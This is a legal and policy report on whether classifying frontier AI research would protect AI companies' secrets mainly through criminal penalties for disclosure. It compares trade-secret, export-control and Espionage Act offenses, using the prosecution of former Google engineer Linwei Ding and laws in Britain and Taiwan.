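# Criminal penalties for disclosure as the main protection gained by classifying AI

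## What would it mean to classify an AI company's secrets?

Classification is a government's formal decision that information must stay secret to protect national security. The United States classifies weapons plans, intelligence sources and code-breaking methods, for example. Some proposals would also classify frontier artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the most capable models and the research behind them. Much of this belongs to private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which already guard their work with trade-secret law, contracts and their own security staff. One protection that classification would add is the threat of prison for anyone who discloses the information.

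Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that only a government could keep such secrets from a determined foreign state. He listed the power to "threaten imprisonment for leaking secrets" among the government's tools. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) called classifying AI research a sound policy but did not urge that it come first. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) asked Washington to treat the security of AI labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

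The closest thing to a current proposal concerns cryptography. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold security clearances before they do sensitive cryptographic work (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The agency is also considering a right to see significant code-breaking results first, and the sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at its request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements. They also cover only one field of research and would not apply to most of what an AI company knows.

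### Weights and insights

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called model weights, that hold what the model learned in training. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computer chips can run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, points out that a thief with the weights has a working system immediately, without paying for further research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states should protect weights mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states.

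The file is convenient to guard because it is stored in a specific place. A company can keep it on a few servers, limit who may log in, and watch for any large transfer out.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. They include network designs, ways of choosing training data, methods for tuning a model after its main training, and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run. According to the RAND report, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

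Insights range from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code, and the important ones aren't necessarily long. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

An engineer who resigns can leave the weights behind but still remember an insight. Stealing weights requires getting into a machine and moving a large file, whereas a thief may be able to get a short insight just by asking someone the right question. An insight is also harder to value. It is of little use to a thief who lacks chips, data and engineers, but a well-equipped rival can apply it to every later model it trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years. The two assets overlap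 a little, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

### How companies protect them now

The main legal protection is trade secrecy. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) for trade-secret crimes, almost any technical or business information qualifies if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Weights and insights can both meet that test. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, tells jurors that facts an employee has memorized may still be trade secrets.

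Trade secret law forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means", such as theft, bribery, breach of a duty of secrecy or electronic espionage. It permits independent discovery and reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by studying it. A technique that becomes generally known is no longer a trade secret, whoever was to blame for the leak.

A company also protects its secrets with contracts. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise not to reveal information, and the usual remedy for a breach is a civil suit for money or a court order to stop. Prosecutors normally have no part in such a suit, but they can bring charges for trade-secret theft, which is a crime under a 1996 federal statute. Criminal law therefore already gives an AI company's secrets some protection.

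The company also has its own controls, such as passwords and permissions, restricted code repositories, monitoring of unusual downloads, and limits on who may enter which project. These keep people out and help the company show a court that it took the reasonable measures the law demands. It is hard to know from outside how thoroughly the leading labs apply them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who grade defenses for insights on a five-level scale, say only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures on the lower levels. Aschenbrenner, a former insider, was much harsher in 2024. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, though this is one person's view and is now two years old.

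A company may stamp its documents "confidential" or sort them into tiers, which security staff often call data classification. These private labels don't create security clearances or bring the documents under the laws against revealing classified information.

### What comes with classification

Presidents have set most of the government's rules on classification by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The information must belong to the government, come from work by or for the government, or be under its control. It must concern one of eight listed subjects, including cryptology and scientific or technological matters that relate to national security. The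 official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The order bars classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The document carries markings that show its level, the official who classified it, the reason, and the date on which secrecy ends. Each portion of the text needs its own mark, and anyone who later summarizes or copies a classified passage must carry the marks into the new document. If the official cannot settle on an earlier date, secrecy lasts ten years, or up to twenty-five if the material is sensitive enough. Both periods are far longer than necessary for an insight that stays valuable for only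 months.

According to The IT Law Wiki's summary of the order, a person must generally be found eligible, sign an NDA and have a need to know before seeing classified information. The finding of eligibility is the security clearance, which the government grants if it decides after an investigation that it can trust the person with secrets. Need-to-know further limits cleared people to what their own work requires, so a Top Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to read every Top Secret file. The NDA is a promise to the government, so contracts still apply alongside criminal law after classification.

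Staff also may not take classified material off the premises without permission, and they must work on it in approved buildings and on approved computers. For the most sensitive AI work, *Situational Awareness* calls for data centers with no connection to outside networks and would have all researchers work from Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), which are secure rooms. These are one author's proposals, and marking a document Secret does not by itself require a company to rebuild its data centers to that standard.

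A person who reveals classified information can also face criminal prosecution, chiefly under the Espionage Act of 1917. The Act's main offenses protect "national defense information", a category that overlaps with classified information but is not identical to it.

These protections continue after a leak because, under *Executive Order 13526*, information stays classified even when someone has disclosed it without permission. A leaked trade secret, by contrast, may permanently lose its legal protection. The difference is only a legal one, since foreign engineers who have read a leaked memo will still know what it says.

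### One technique under both systems

Suppose a researcher at an American lab finds a better order in which to feed data to a model during training, which cuts the computing cost by a third. The technique exists in a few hundred lines of code, a ten-page memo, and the memories of fifteen colleagues. Real training recipes also take these forms, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and each can be stolen in a different way. Someone can copy the code, take the memo, or get a colleague to reveal the idea in conversation.

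As a trade secret, the technique belongs to the company. The fifteen have signed NDAs, the code sits in a restricted repository, and the memo is visible to the project team. A year later the researcher moves to a competitor. If the competitor uses the technique, the company can sue, but it must show that the technique was secret, that the company took reasonable care to keep it secret, and that the researcher disclosed it in breach of a duty. If the competitor's own engineers had already worked out the same data order, the company loses. In a serious case, a federal prosecutor might bring charges for trade-secret theft.

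Suppose instead that the lab developed the technique under a government contract. The lab believes the technique may need classifying, so it protects the material and sends it to the agency concerned, which has thirty days to decide. An official marks it Secret. Staff re-mark the memo paragraph by paragraph and move the code to approved machines. Of the fifteen people who know the technique, perhaps nine get clearances and need it for their work. The other six lose access to the documents, though they still remember what they read. The researcher could be among the six. One of the two sources in the Geo News report says the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to see it.

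If the researcher changes jobs after the technique is classified, the duty to keep it secret still applies, and the government can prosecute a disclosure whether or not the former employer wants to sue. But the technique is as easy to explain as it was before. Classification has limited how many more people will learn it, tightened security around written copies, and increased the penalties for disclosing it.

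Classifying a company's training technique does not restrict a stranger who independently has the same idea. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes ordinary classified information as open until a government act makes it secret, and no official has acted on the stranger's version. Even if one had, a stranger abroad would have little reason to care. The exception is certain nuclear weapons data, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret from the moment of its creation, even when a student works it out alone.

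### The claim and the four ways of losing a secret

This report examines the claim that criminal liability for disclosure, backed by clearances and need-to-know rules, is the main protection an AI company's secrets would gain from classification. The claim assumes that the classification is lawful. Whether it could be lawful is a separate question.

The claim that criminal penalties are the main protection gained by classifying AI has two parts. The first is that, of all the measures that come with classification, the penalties do most to lower the chance of losing a secret. The second is that they work on insiders who would leak deliberately and on staff who would otherwise be careless, but hardly at all on foreign hackers or on rivals who make the same discovery. Either part can be false while the other is true. If prison frightens insiders but isolated computers and background checks prevent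 more losses, the second part is true and the first is false. The penalties might also be the largest addition and still a small one, because the people they are aimed at already face prison for stealing trade secrets. The test is how much classification changes the chance of a loss, and a long maximum sentence in a statute is at best indirect evidence of that.

The answer is likely to vary with how the secret gets out. There are four ways to consider.

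*Deliberate insiders* are employees or contractors who take or reveal a secret on purpose, for money, out of loyalty to another country, to help a new employer or as a matter of conscience. *Situational Awareness* raises the possibility that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to anyone who knows the right secrets. The threat of prison applies most clearly to deliberate insiders, because their identities are known and they can weigh the risk beforehand.

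*Careless disclosure* happens without bad intent, as when someone says too much in a conference talk or to a friend at another lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count such slips among the major risks to insights and warn that technical controls alone cannot deal with them. It is less clear how a penalty would affect people who do not realize they are revealing anything.

*Hacking by foreign states* is the most direct threat to weights, since a file can be copied from another continent. In the cryptography dispute too, VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. Foreign hackers will seldom come before an American court.

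In *independent rediscovery*, a team that has never seen the secret arrives at the same result without any leak. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian expects this to defeat the NSA's plans, and told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. He was speaking of mathematics, where a result is the same for everyone who finds it. A rival who trains an equally good AI model, however, ends up with different weights. Reverse engineering is similar to rediscovery, since outsiders can infer some techniques from how a public model behaves.

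Actual cases can mix these categories. If a foreign intelligence service pays an employee to copy a file, the loss counts as a deliberate insider leak, because the law could deter the employee. If the service steals the employee's password and copies the file itself, the loss counts as hacking.

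## What criminal law already protects AI secrets without classification?

The main criminal law that already protects AI secrets in the United States is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which covers trade-secret theft. Explaining certain technology to a foreigner can also be a crime under export-control law, and computer-crime law covers hacking. The protection that criminal penalties for disclosing classified information would add therefore depends on what these laws don't cover.

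### The Economic Espionage Act

The Economic Espionage Act contains two offenses. Section 1832 of Title 18 of the United States Code covers ordinary trade-secret theft, whoever the thief means to help. Section 1831 covers theft that helps a foreign government and carries heavier penalties.

Under section 1832, a prosecutor must prove that the information was a trade secret connected with a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, and that the accused knowingly took, copied, passed on or received it without permission. The prosecutor must also prove that the accused intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically from the secret, and either intended to injure the owner or knew that the theft would do so. The maximum penalty for an individual is ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine on each count.

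The offense covers anyone who "communicates" or "conveys" a trade secret, as well as anyone who copies files, so an engineer who describes a training technique to a rival over dinner can commit it if the other elements are present. Attempts and conspiracies are also punishable.

Section 1831 covers the same acts but requires that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality", which means a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or dominates. The prosecutor does not have to show that anyone stood to gain economically or that the owner would suffer. The maximum penalty rises to fifteen years in prison and a $5 million fine.

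Section 1832's economic benefit requirement leaves a gap. An employee might give a newspaper a memo about a new training method because they believe the public should know what the company is building. That might destroy the trade secret, but the employee did not mean to enrich anyone. Section 1832 is hard to apply to that case, and section 1831 does not apply unless the employee meant or knew that a foreign government would benefit. The same is true of an engineer who reveals a secret to impress a friend. The Act also gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime.

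Hacking is a separate crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A first offender who breaks into a company's computers and takes valuable information can face up to five years in prison, and the prosecutor need not prove that the information was a trade secret. The Act is much less useful against insiders, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone allowed to open a file does not violate the Act by opening it for a forbidden purpose.

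### Lawsuits and nondisclosure agreements

A company can also sue, and it must show only that its claims are more likely than not to be true, whereas a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal court can order someone to stop using or disclosing a secret and award money for the owner's losses or the other side's unjust gains. The court can add up to twice that sum if the conduct was willful and malicious. In extraordinary cases, a judge can have officers seize the stolen material before the other side hears of the suit.

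An NDA gives the company a second ground for suing. It can cover confidential information that might not qualify as a trade secret, and the company does not have to prove that the employee meant to enrich anyone. An NDA is therefore easier to use than section 1832 against an employee who talks to a newspaper, though the company still has to convince a court that the agreement is enforceable and that the disclosure caused harm.

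Money judgments work best against defendants who can pay them. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, took files with him when he left, and Uber later bought his new company. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber and settled in 2018 for Uber shares then worth about $245 million. An individual employee could not pay that much, and a foreign startup with no American assets might ignore the judgment.

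### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The prosecution of Linwei Ding is the most thorough test of these laws on AI secrets. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software that helps its data centers make efficient use of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used to train and run AI models.

Google already had many of the protections that a company can adopt for itself. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google logged file transfers, checked logins for signs of malicious activity and trained staff to protect its secrets. Only employees whose duties related to the subject could see the material at issue in the case. Ding was one of them, and he had signed an agreement to hold confidential information "in strict confidence" and not to keep copies when he left.

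On May 21, 2022 he began uploading Google's confidential information to a personal cloud account. He copied text from internal documents into the Apple Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. By May 2, 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's later count as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that the charges rested on 105 documents, which prosecutors sorted into seven categories of trade secret.

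Those documents described the hardware and software behind Google's AI. Some gave the design of its tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips it develops for AI, and of the machines built around them. Others covered its GPU systems, the software that coordinates large numbers of chips, and a network card that moves data quickly between them. Ding was not charged with taking model weights or a recipe for training a particular model. A competitor could have used these files to design a supercomputer for training its own AI models, but not to run Google's.

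Within a month of the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had also founded Zhisuan, a Shanghai company that proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company. He sent a Zhisuan chat group a document stating that the company had experience with Google's computing platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it".

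Google noticed when Ding uploaded more files from China to a second personal account in December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Its staff then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. They also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China.

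Google searched that history nineteen months after the first upload. The logs and the files in his accounts then gave prosecutors a detailed record of what he had copied and when. An employee who memorizes a secret and repeats it aloud leaves much less evidence, whether or not the secret is classified.

### The conviction and the partial acquittal

Prosecutors charged Ding with one count of trade-secret theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories. His lawyers disputed that the documents were trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), they told the jury that the government and Google were trying to turn the company's rules for employees into criminal law.

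The jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026, after an eleven-day trial. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic-espionage charges.

The espionage counts had looked doubtful for some time. In 2025 Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss them because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, holding that section 1831 has no such requirement despite the word "espionage" in its title, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors still had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit China's government, and Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2024) records that the judge found it "dubious" that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself.

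After the trial, the argument was about dates. The government argued that Ding committed the thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, when he copied the files to his cloud account, but its best evidence of a link to the Chinese state came from later in 2023. In November he circulated a presentation that cited Chinese policies on AI. In December he prepared an application to a government-backed talent program in Shanghai, in which he said his product would help China reach an international level of computing power. A Zhisuan memo from the same month described plans to serve state agencies and universities.

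Prosecutors argued that a jury could infer from Ding's later actions that he had planned to work with state bodies from the beginning. Judge Chhabria thought this a "real stretch". Prosecutors also pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, when his interest in state customers was already on record. They argued that the uploads and the download were part of one continuing crime. The judge replied that they had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft of trade secrets.

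On June 29 the judge put off the question of intent and upheld the rest of the verdict, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported. On August 20 he acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts but left the seven theft convictions in place. According to Reuters, he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

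Ding's incompetence seems to have helped him win a partial acquittal. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defense official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had gone on "a marketing spree" with Google's technology. But the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and it did not prove that Ding had deliberately colluded with the state. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, by the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), also concludes that timing and even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent.

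The ruling leaves section 1831 hard to use against employees who take secrets to a private Chinese company. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. Many founders in China, as elsewhere, will eventually want state customers, but prosecutors must show that the defendant already had that hope when taking the secrets. Some Espionage Act offenses do not require proof of benefit to a foreign government, though they have their own mental elements that are difficult to prove.

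Section 1832 covered Ding's conduct, and the jury's verdict on the counts under that section survived, so the acquittal did not show a gap in existing law. The acquittal removed the higher maximum sentence and the official finding that he had acted for China's benefit.

### A sentence of less than a year

Ding still faced up to ten years on each of the seven theft counts. His lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show Ding meant to cause one. They also cited the judge's earlier finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his startup going.

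On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000.

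The defense's argument about loss reflects the federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow. For economic crimes, the guidelines recommend longer terms as the financial loss grows, and they count intended loss as well as actual loss. This approach suits a stolen customer list better than an AI secret. If a thief copies a file and fails to build anything with it, the owner may lose very little money, even though a more capable organization could have used the same file to great effect. A national security law can address that danger directly.

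Other defendants have received longer sentences under section 1832. Chenguang Gong, an engineer and a dual citizen of the United States and China, transferred more than 3,600 files from a company in the Los Angeles area. The files included technology for detecting nuclear missile launches and for helping American fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. Gong pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft. The Department of Justice announced a sentence of 46 months, with a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution.

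That is nearly four times Ding's prison term, on one count instead of seven. The two cases differ in several ways, including the judge and the plea, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. But it shows that a court can punish the theft of militarily important technology with years in prison under ordinary trade-secret law.

Levandowski's case falls between them. He admitted taking one Google trade secret to benefit himself and Uber, and agreed that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million, according to the Department of Justice. Prosecutors dropped 32 other charges, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving it.

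Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Hess (2026) counts five sanctioned Chinese entities in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Officials can impose sanctions without proving a crime to a jury, and can use them against companies that would be hard to bring to trial.

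Such companies are difficult to try. In July 2026 the Justice Department abandoned its prosecution of the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and three subsidiaries. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that the department asked the court to dismiss the charges with prejudice, which means prosecutors cannot bring them again. Section 1831 was written for thefts backed by a foreign state, but a long maximum prison sentence is of little use against an organization, because an organization cannot be imprisoned.

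### Export controls as a law against disclosure

Export-control law comes closer to classification, because it lets the government restrict information that a private company owns. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need a license for export to particular countries. A person who willfully breaks the rules faces up to twenty years in prison, twice the maximum for trade-secret theft, and a $1 million fine for each violation. The department can also impose civil penalties without proving that the violation was willful.

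The export regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". A release can be a conversation, an email or an inspection of equipment that reveals how it works. American citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status do not count as foreign persons.

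Suppose that exporting the new data-ordering technique from the earlier example to China required a license. Explaining it to a Chinese colleague working in California on a temporary visa would also require a license. An inventor who knowingly explained it without one could commit a crime, even if the employer approved and the inventor did not seek to profit. Section 1832 would not apply, because the company had agreed to the disclosure.

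This makes some disclosures a crime under export control law, but only where the rules require a license for the technology and the country concerned. The law does not stop the inventor from telling an American at a rival lab. It also generally does not cover information that is already published, or research that a university intends to publish, so a company may be free to publish in a journal what it could not have explained privately to a foreign employee. Classification would forbid all of these disclosures unless the recipient was authorized.

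The government has gone back and forth on whether to place export controls on AI models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its control list. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026 the government issued an order on two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. How far an export restriction works as a secrecy law depends on its wording. If it covers only the weights or access to the finished model, staff can still discuss how they trained it. If it also covers the technology needed to develop the model, many ordinary conversations with foreign employees inside a lab would require a license.

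Export controls could therefore provide part of the protection that classification offers, including a heavy criminal penalty, without clearances or marked documents. The government would have to describe the techniques it wanted to control, either in public rules or in orders to particular companies. That is awkward for an algorithmic insight, because a precise description may reveal part of it and a vague one leaves staff unsure what they may say.

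### Britain and Taiwan

Other countries have gone further in punishing the disclosure of industrial secrets, without classifying them. Britain's National Security Act 2023 contains two relevant offenses. The first, in section 1, covers "protected information", which is information to which access is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be restricted, to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. The information does not have to be classified. A person commits the offense by obtaining or disclosing it for a purpose that they know, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the country's safety or interests. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

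Section 2 covers trade secrets and carries up to fourteen years in prison. The information must have commercial value that would fall if it became generally known, and it must be of a kind that an owner could be expected to protect. The accused must have known, or had reason to know, that they had no authority to obtain or disclose it. Prosecutors need not show that the disclosure threatened national security.

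Both offenses also require a connection with a foreign power. The accused must either have acted for or on behalf of one, when they knew or ought to have known this, or have intended to benefit one. An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service through a front company would find it harder to plead ignorance under this test than under section 1831. Someone like Ding might still avoid conviction, since the American judge found no proof that he meant to help the state when he copied the files, and working for oneself is not acting on behalf of a foreign power.

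Taiwan has closed that gap for selected technologies. Under 2022 amendments to its National Security Act, the government lists "national core key technologies", and stealing trade secrets that involve them carries special penalties. The first list, published in December 2023, had 22 entries, including methods for making chips at 14 nanometers and below. Stealing such a secret for a foreign country, mainland China or a hostile foreign force carries five to twelve years in prison. A second offense, taking the secret with the intent that it be used outside Taiwan, carries three to ten years and requires no link to a government. If Ding had taken listed technology from a Taiwanese company to build a business in Shanghai, prosecutors could have charged him under the second offense without proving what he hoped to do for the Chinese state.

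The best-known case under the Taiwanese law concerns the 2-nanometer manufacturing process of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees. Prosecutors alleged that one of them, Chen Li-ming, had moved to the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment, and had asked former colleagues for confidential data to help it win more of TSMC's business. They asked the court to imprison him for fourteen years. The alleged beneficiary was a commercial supplier from a friendly country, and the process remained a company secret throughout, but stealing it was a national security crime because Taiwan had put the technology on a list.

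## What crimes does classification add?

The United States has no counterpart to Taiwan's list of protected technologies, and classification does not fully fill that gap, because no American law punishes every disclosure of classified information. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023) describes a patchwork of statutes that depend on what the information is, who reveals it and why, and who receives it. An engineer who leaks a memo marked Secret has broken the rules for handling classified information, but has committed a crime only if one of those statutes applies.

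Congress has tried to fill the gaps. In 2000 it passed a bill to make all leaks of classified information criminal, but President Clinton vetoed it, fearing that it would discourage officials from legitimate public discussion. In 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft told Congress that existing statutes were enough to prosecute leakers "if they can be identified". Another bill, described in *Senate Bill Would Make Leaks a Felony* (Aftergood, 2011), would have made it a felony for government employees and contractors to disclose classified information in breach of their nondisclosure agreements, but it did not become law either.

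### The general offense

Prosecutors would most likely charge a leaker at an AI company under section 793 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, part of the Espionage Act. The section, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, protects documents and information "relating to the national defense" and does not mention classified information. Most of its offenses apply to anyone, inside government or out.

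Subsection (d) covers people who hold the material lawfully, such as a researcher cleared to work on a classified project. They commit a crime if they willfully pass it to someone "not entitled to receive it" or willfully keep it after an official entitled to it demands it back.

Subsection (e) covers people who hold the material without authorization, such as a researcher who has copied a classified memo to a home computer or a friend who receives the copy. They commit a crime if they willfully pass it on. They also commit a crime if they willfully keep it instead of handing it to the proper official, even if nobody has demanded it.

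Subsection (f) covers people entrusted with the material who let it be lost, stolen or removed through gross negligence, or who know of such a loss and do not promptly report it to a superior. Subsection (g) punishes conspiracy, so two engineers who plan a leak together both face the full penalty once either takes a step to carry it out. The remaining offenses, in subsections (a) to (c), are gathering, copying and receiving defense material with intent or reason to believe that it is to be used against the United States or to a foreign nation's advantage.

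The maximum for each of these crimes is ten years in prison and a fine. The court must also order offenders to forfeit anything a foreign government paid them.

### Offenses for spies, codes and government staff

Section 794 covers what courts call classic spying. It applies to anyone who sends national defense information to a foreign government, party or military force, intending or having reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum penalty is life in prison, except in limited circumstances where a court can impose the death penalty, such as when the offense exposed an American agent who then died, or directly concerned nuclear weapons, cryptographic information or a major weapons system.

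The recipients forbidden by section 794 include any "subject, or citizen" of the foreign country. This could matter a lot for AI, because the buyer of a stolen technique may well be a private company, and section 1831 is hard to use in such cases. Read literally, section 794 could apply to an employee who sells a classified training method to a private entrepreneur in Shanghai, provided the employee had the required intent or reason to believe. But Mulligan and Elsea describe the section as aimed at agents of foreign governments, and a court might hesitate to allow a possible life sentence for a sale to a startup.

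Section 798 does use the word "classified". The section, titled *Disclosure of classified information* in the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who knowingly and willfully discloses or publishes classified information about the codes, ciphers or cryptographic systems of the United States or a foreign government. It also protects communications intelligence. The maximum sentence is ten years. Mulligan and Elsea read the section as requiring that the disclosure harm American interests or help a foreign government at American expense, but it can also be read as applying that condition only to people who "use" the information.

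If the NSA's proposals led the government to classify AI-generated attacks on its ciphers, section 798 might cover those attacks, but it would not cover a better way of training language models.

Two other statutes depend on a person's relationship with the government. Section 1924 of Title 18 applies to federal officers, employees, contractors and consultants who knowingly remove classified documents without authority and intend to keep them in an unauthorized location. The offense doesn't require showing the documents to anyone. In 2018, Congress raised the maximum prison sentence from one year to five. The U.S. Code's *Unauthorized removal and retention of classified documents or material* (2023) limits the offense to information that the government "originated, owned, or possessed". The executive order on classification also lets officials classify information that is only under the government's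 control. A technique that a company invented and kept on its own servers might therefore fall outside section 1924 even after an official had classified it.

Section 783 of Title 50 forbids government officers and employees to give classified information to someone they know or have reason to believe is a foreign government's agent. The agent who receives it also commits a crime. Offenders face up to ten years in prison and may never again hold federal office. A federal appeals court held in *Scarbeck v. United States* (1962) that prosecutors need not prove that the documents were properly classified. The staff of a private AI lab are not government employees, so this offense would matter mainly if the government took over the lab or ran its own project.

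Classification can also raise the penalty for hacking. A hacker who takes classified information and willfully keeps it or passes it on faces up to ten years in prison for a first offense, if the hacker had reason to believe that the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The ordinary maximum for taking valuable company information is five years.

### The Atomic Energy Act as a model

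Congress could also write a separate secrecy law for AI, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the obvious model. It protects "Restricted Data", a legal category of information about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Anyone who discloses such data with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage faces up to life in prison and a $100,000 fine. Someone who only had reason to believe the disclosure would have that effect faces up to ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine. Separate provisions apply to government employees and contractors.

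The Act also allows the Attorney General to ask a court to stop a violation before it happens. Zhang and Henderson describe how the government used this power in 1979 to obtain a temporary order against a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. The Espionage Act offenses above only allow punishment after a disclosure, which is of limited use once an algorithmic insight has spread.

An AI statute of this kind could name what it protects, such as the weights of models above a certain capability level. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the stolen file belonged to that category, but would not have to persuade each jury that it related to national defense. Weights would be fairly easy to define this way, but insights would be much harder, since a category such as "methods that improve AI training" would include much of ordinary computer science.

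### The penalties compared

The table lists these offenses with the laws that already protect company secrets. The prison terms are the maximum for each count.

| Offense | Who can commit it | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 793(d) | Anyone who lawfully holds national defense information | Willful disclosure to someone not entitled to it, or willful retention after an official's demand. For information not in a document or other physical item, also reason to believe it could injure the US or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
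| 18 U.S.C. 793(e) | Anyone who holds it without authorization | The same, except that retention requires no demand | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 793(f) | Anyone entrusted with it | Loss or removal through gross negligence, or failure to report a known loss | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 793(g) | Anyone who joins a conspiracy | An agreement to commit another 793 offense, and an act by one member to carry it out | 10 years |
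| 18 U.S.C. 794 | Anyone | Sending national defense information to a foreign government, force, agent or citizen, with intent or reason to believe it is to be used to injure the US or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in limited cases |
| 18 U.S.C. 798 | Anyone | Knowing and willful disclosure of classified information on codes or communications intelligence | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 1924 | Federal officers, employees, contractors and consultants | Knowing removal of classified documents, with intent to keep them in an unauthorized place | 5 years |
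| 50 U.S.C. 783 | Federal officers and employees, and foreign agents who receive the information | Passing classified information to a known or suspected foreign agent, or receiving it as one | 10 years |
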